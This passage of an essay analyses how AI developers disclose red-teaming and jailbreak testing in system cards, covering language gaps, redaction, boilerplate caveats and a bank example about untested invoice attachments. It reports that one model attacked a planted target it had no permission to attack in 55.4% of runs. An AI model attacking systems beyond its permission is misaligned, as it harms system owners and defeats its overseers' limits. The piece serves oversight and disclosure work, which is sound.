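Language coverage is the largest gap the three cards share. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on a fixed set of harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. That test doesn't show whether anyone tried to jailbreak the cyber safeguards in those languages. A hurried reader could easily assume that the jailbreak testing covered all seven languages too.

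### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers have a reason to keep some details private. If a bank publishes the exact wording of a successful attack before fixing the weakness, thieves could use it. OpenAI describes the safeguard chapters in both of its cards as public summaries of internal reports containing information that could help attackers. When GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in widely used software, OpenAI withheld the product names because some systems might remain unpatched.

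But most entries in the bank's table, such as the testers' hours, their professions and the judge's error rate in English, would be of little use to a thief. Anthropic published the hours and requests for one of its outside teams without revealing how to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI could probably do the same for its four private organisations.

The column of omissions is more sensitive. A thief who reads "The team did not test attachments" learns where to start. He might have tried attachments anyway, since businesses often send invoices that way, but learning about a less obvious gap could save him weeks. The best remedy is to test the gap before launch. If the bank can't do that, it can give the full table to its board and regulator and leave that entry out of the published version until it has run the test.

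McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar compromise. A developer may leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement. The statement would be most useful if it covered what the third party saw and whether the missing details change the conclusion, because "an independent expert reviewed our tests" is as vague as "extensive red teaming".

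Some outside check is important because a company may withhold embarrassing details and cite security as the reason. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries, including Merck, which for years obscured worrying data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. Feffer and colleagues' rule that a team should justify each omission helps, since a reader can see that publishing a prompt might be dangerous but publishing the number of testers probably isn't.

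Developers can also show readers where they have removed text. Anthropic's redacted *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the scope of its redactions. A regulator who sees a redaction can ask for the missing text, but readers may never notice a sentence that was deleted without a mark.

### Caveats that become boilerplate

A second objection is that developers will copy the same warnings into every report and readers will stop noticing them. This already happens to some extent. OpenAI's July and September cards both contain the sentence "Jailbreaks are an endemic issue for AI models", followed by the same remark about the value of giving trusted testers more access. Both statements may be true, but a reader of the second card learns nothing new about GPT-6 Astra from them.

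The wording of results can become routine too. Anthropic wrote on September 1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 used nearly the same words. Anthropic rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it, so a powerful jailbreak that is hard to find might not be rated "critical". The statement is much more informative if the report also gives the hours of testing and the less severe jailbreaks that testers found.

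A caveat is probably boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in a report on another system. One of OpenAI's caveats about GPT-6 Astra could not be reused this way. OpenAI gave each model extremely difficult hacking challenges and planted an easier target, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

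OpenAI then explains that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks because it involved only two planted services, in unusually hard challenges. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits and recorded the change in a dated log. Readers can tell from this caveat what further test would help, such as one with ordinary office software instead of the planted services.

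The bank's fourth column has the same purpose. Whoever fills it in has to name, for each omission, a conclusion that it weakens. If an omission doesn't weaken any conclusion a reader might draw, the bank can leave it out, which keeps the table short. The omissions most likely to change a decision, such as untested attachments, belong in the same paragraph as the main result, where a busy board member will see them.

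It is uncertain how much this would improve decisions. Feffer and colleagues leave the evaluation of their list of questions to future research. The bank's board could also read the table carefully and still approve the launch. A caveat is harder to ignore if the bank attaches an action to it. For example, the bank could block the assistant from paying invoices that arrive as attachments until a team has tested that route.
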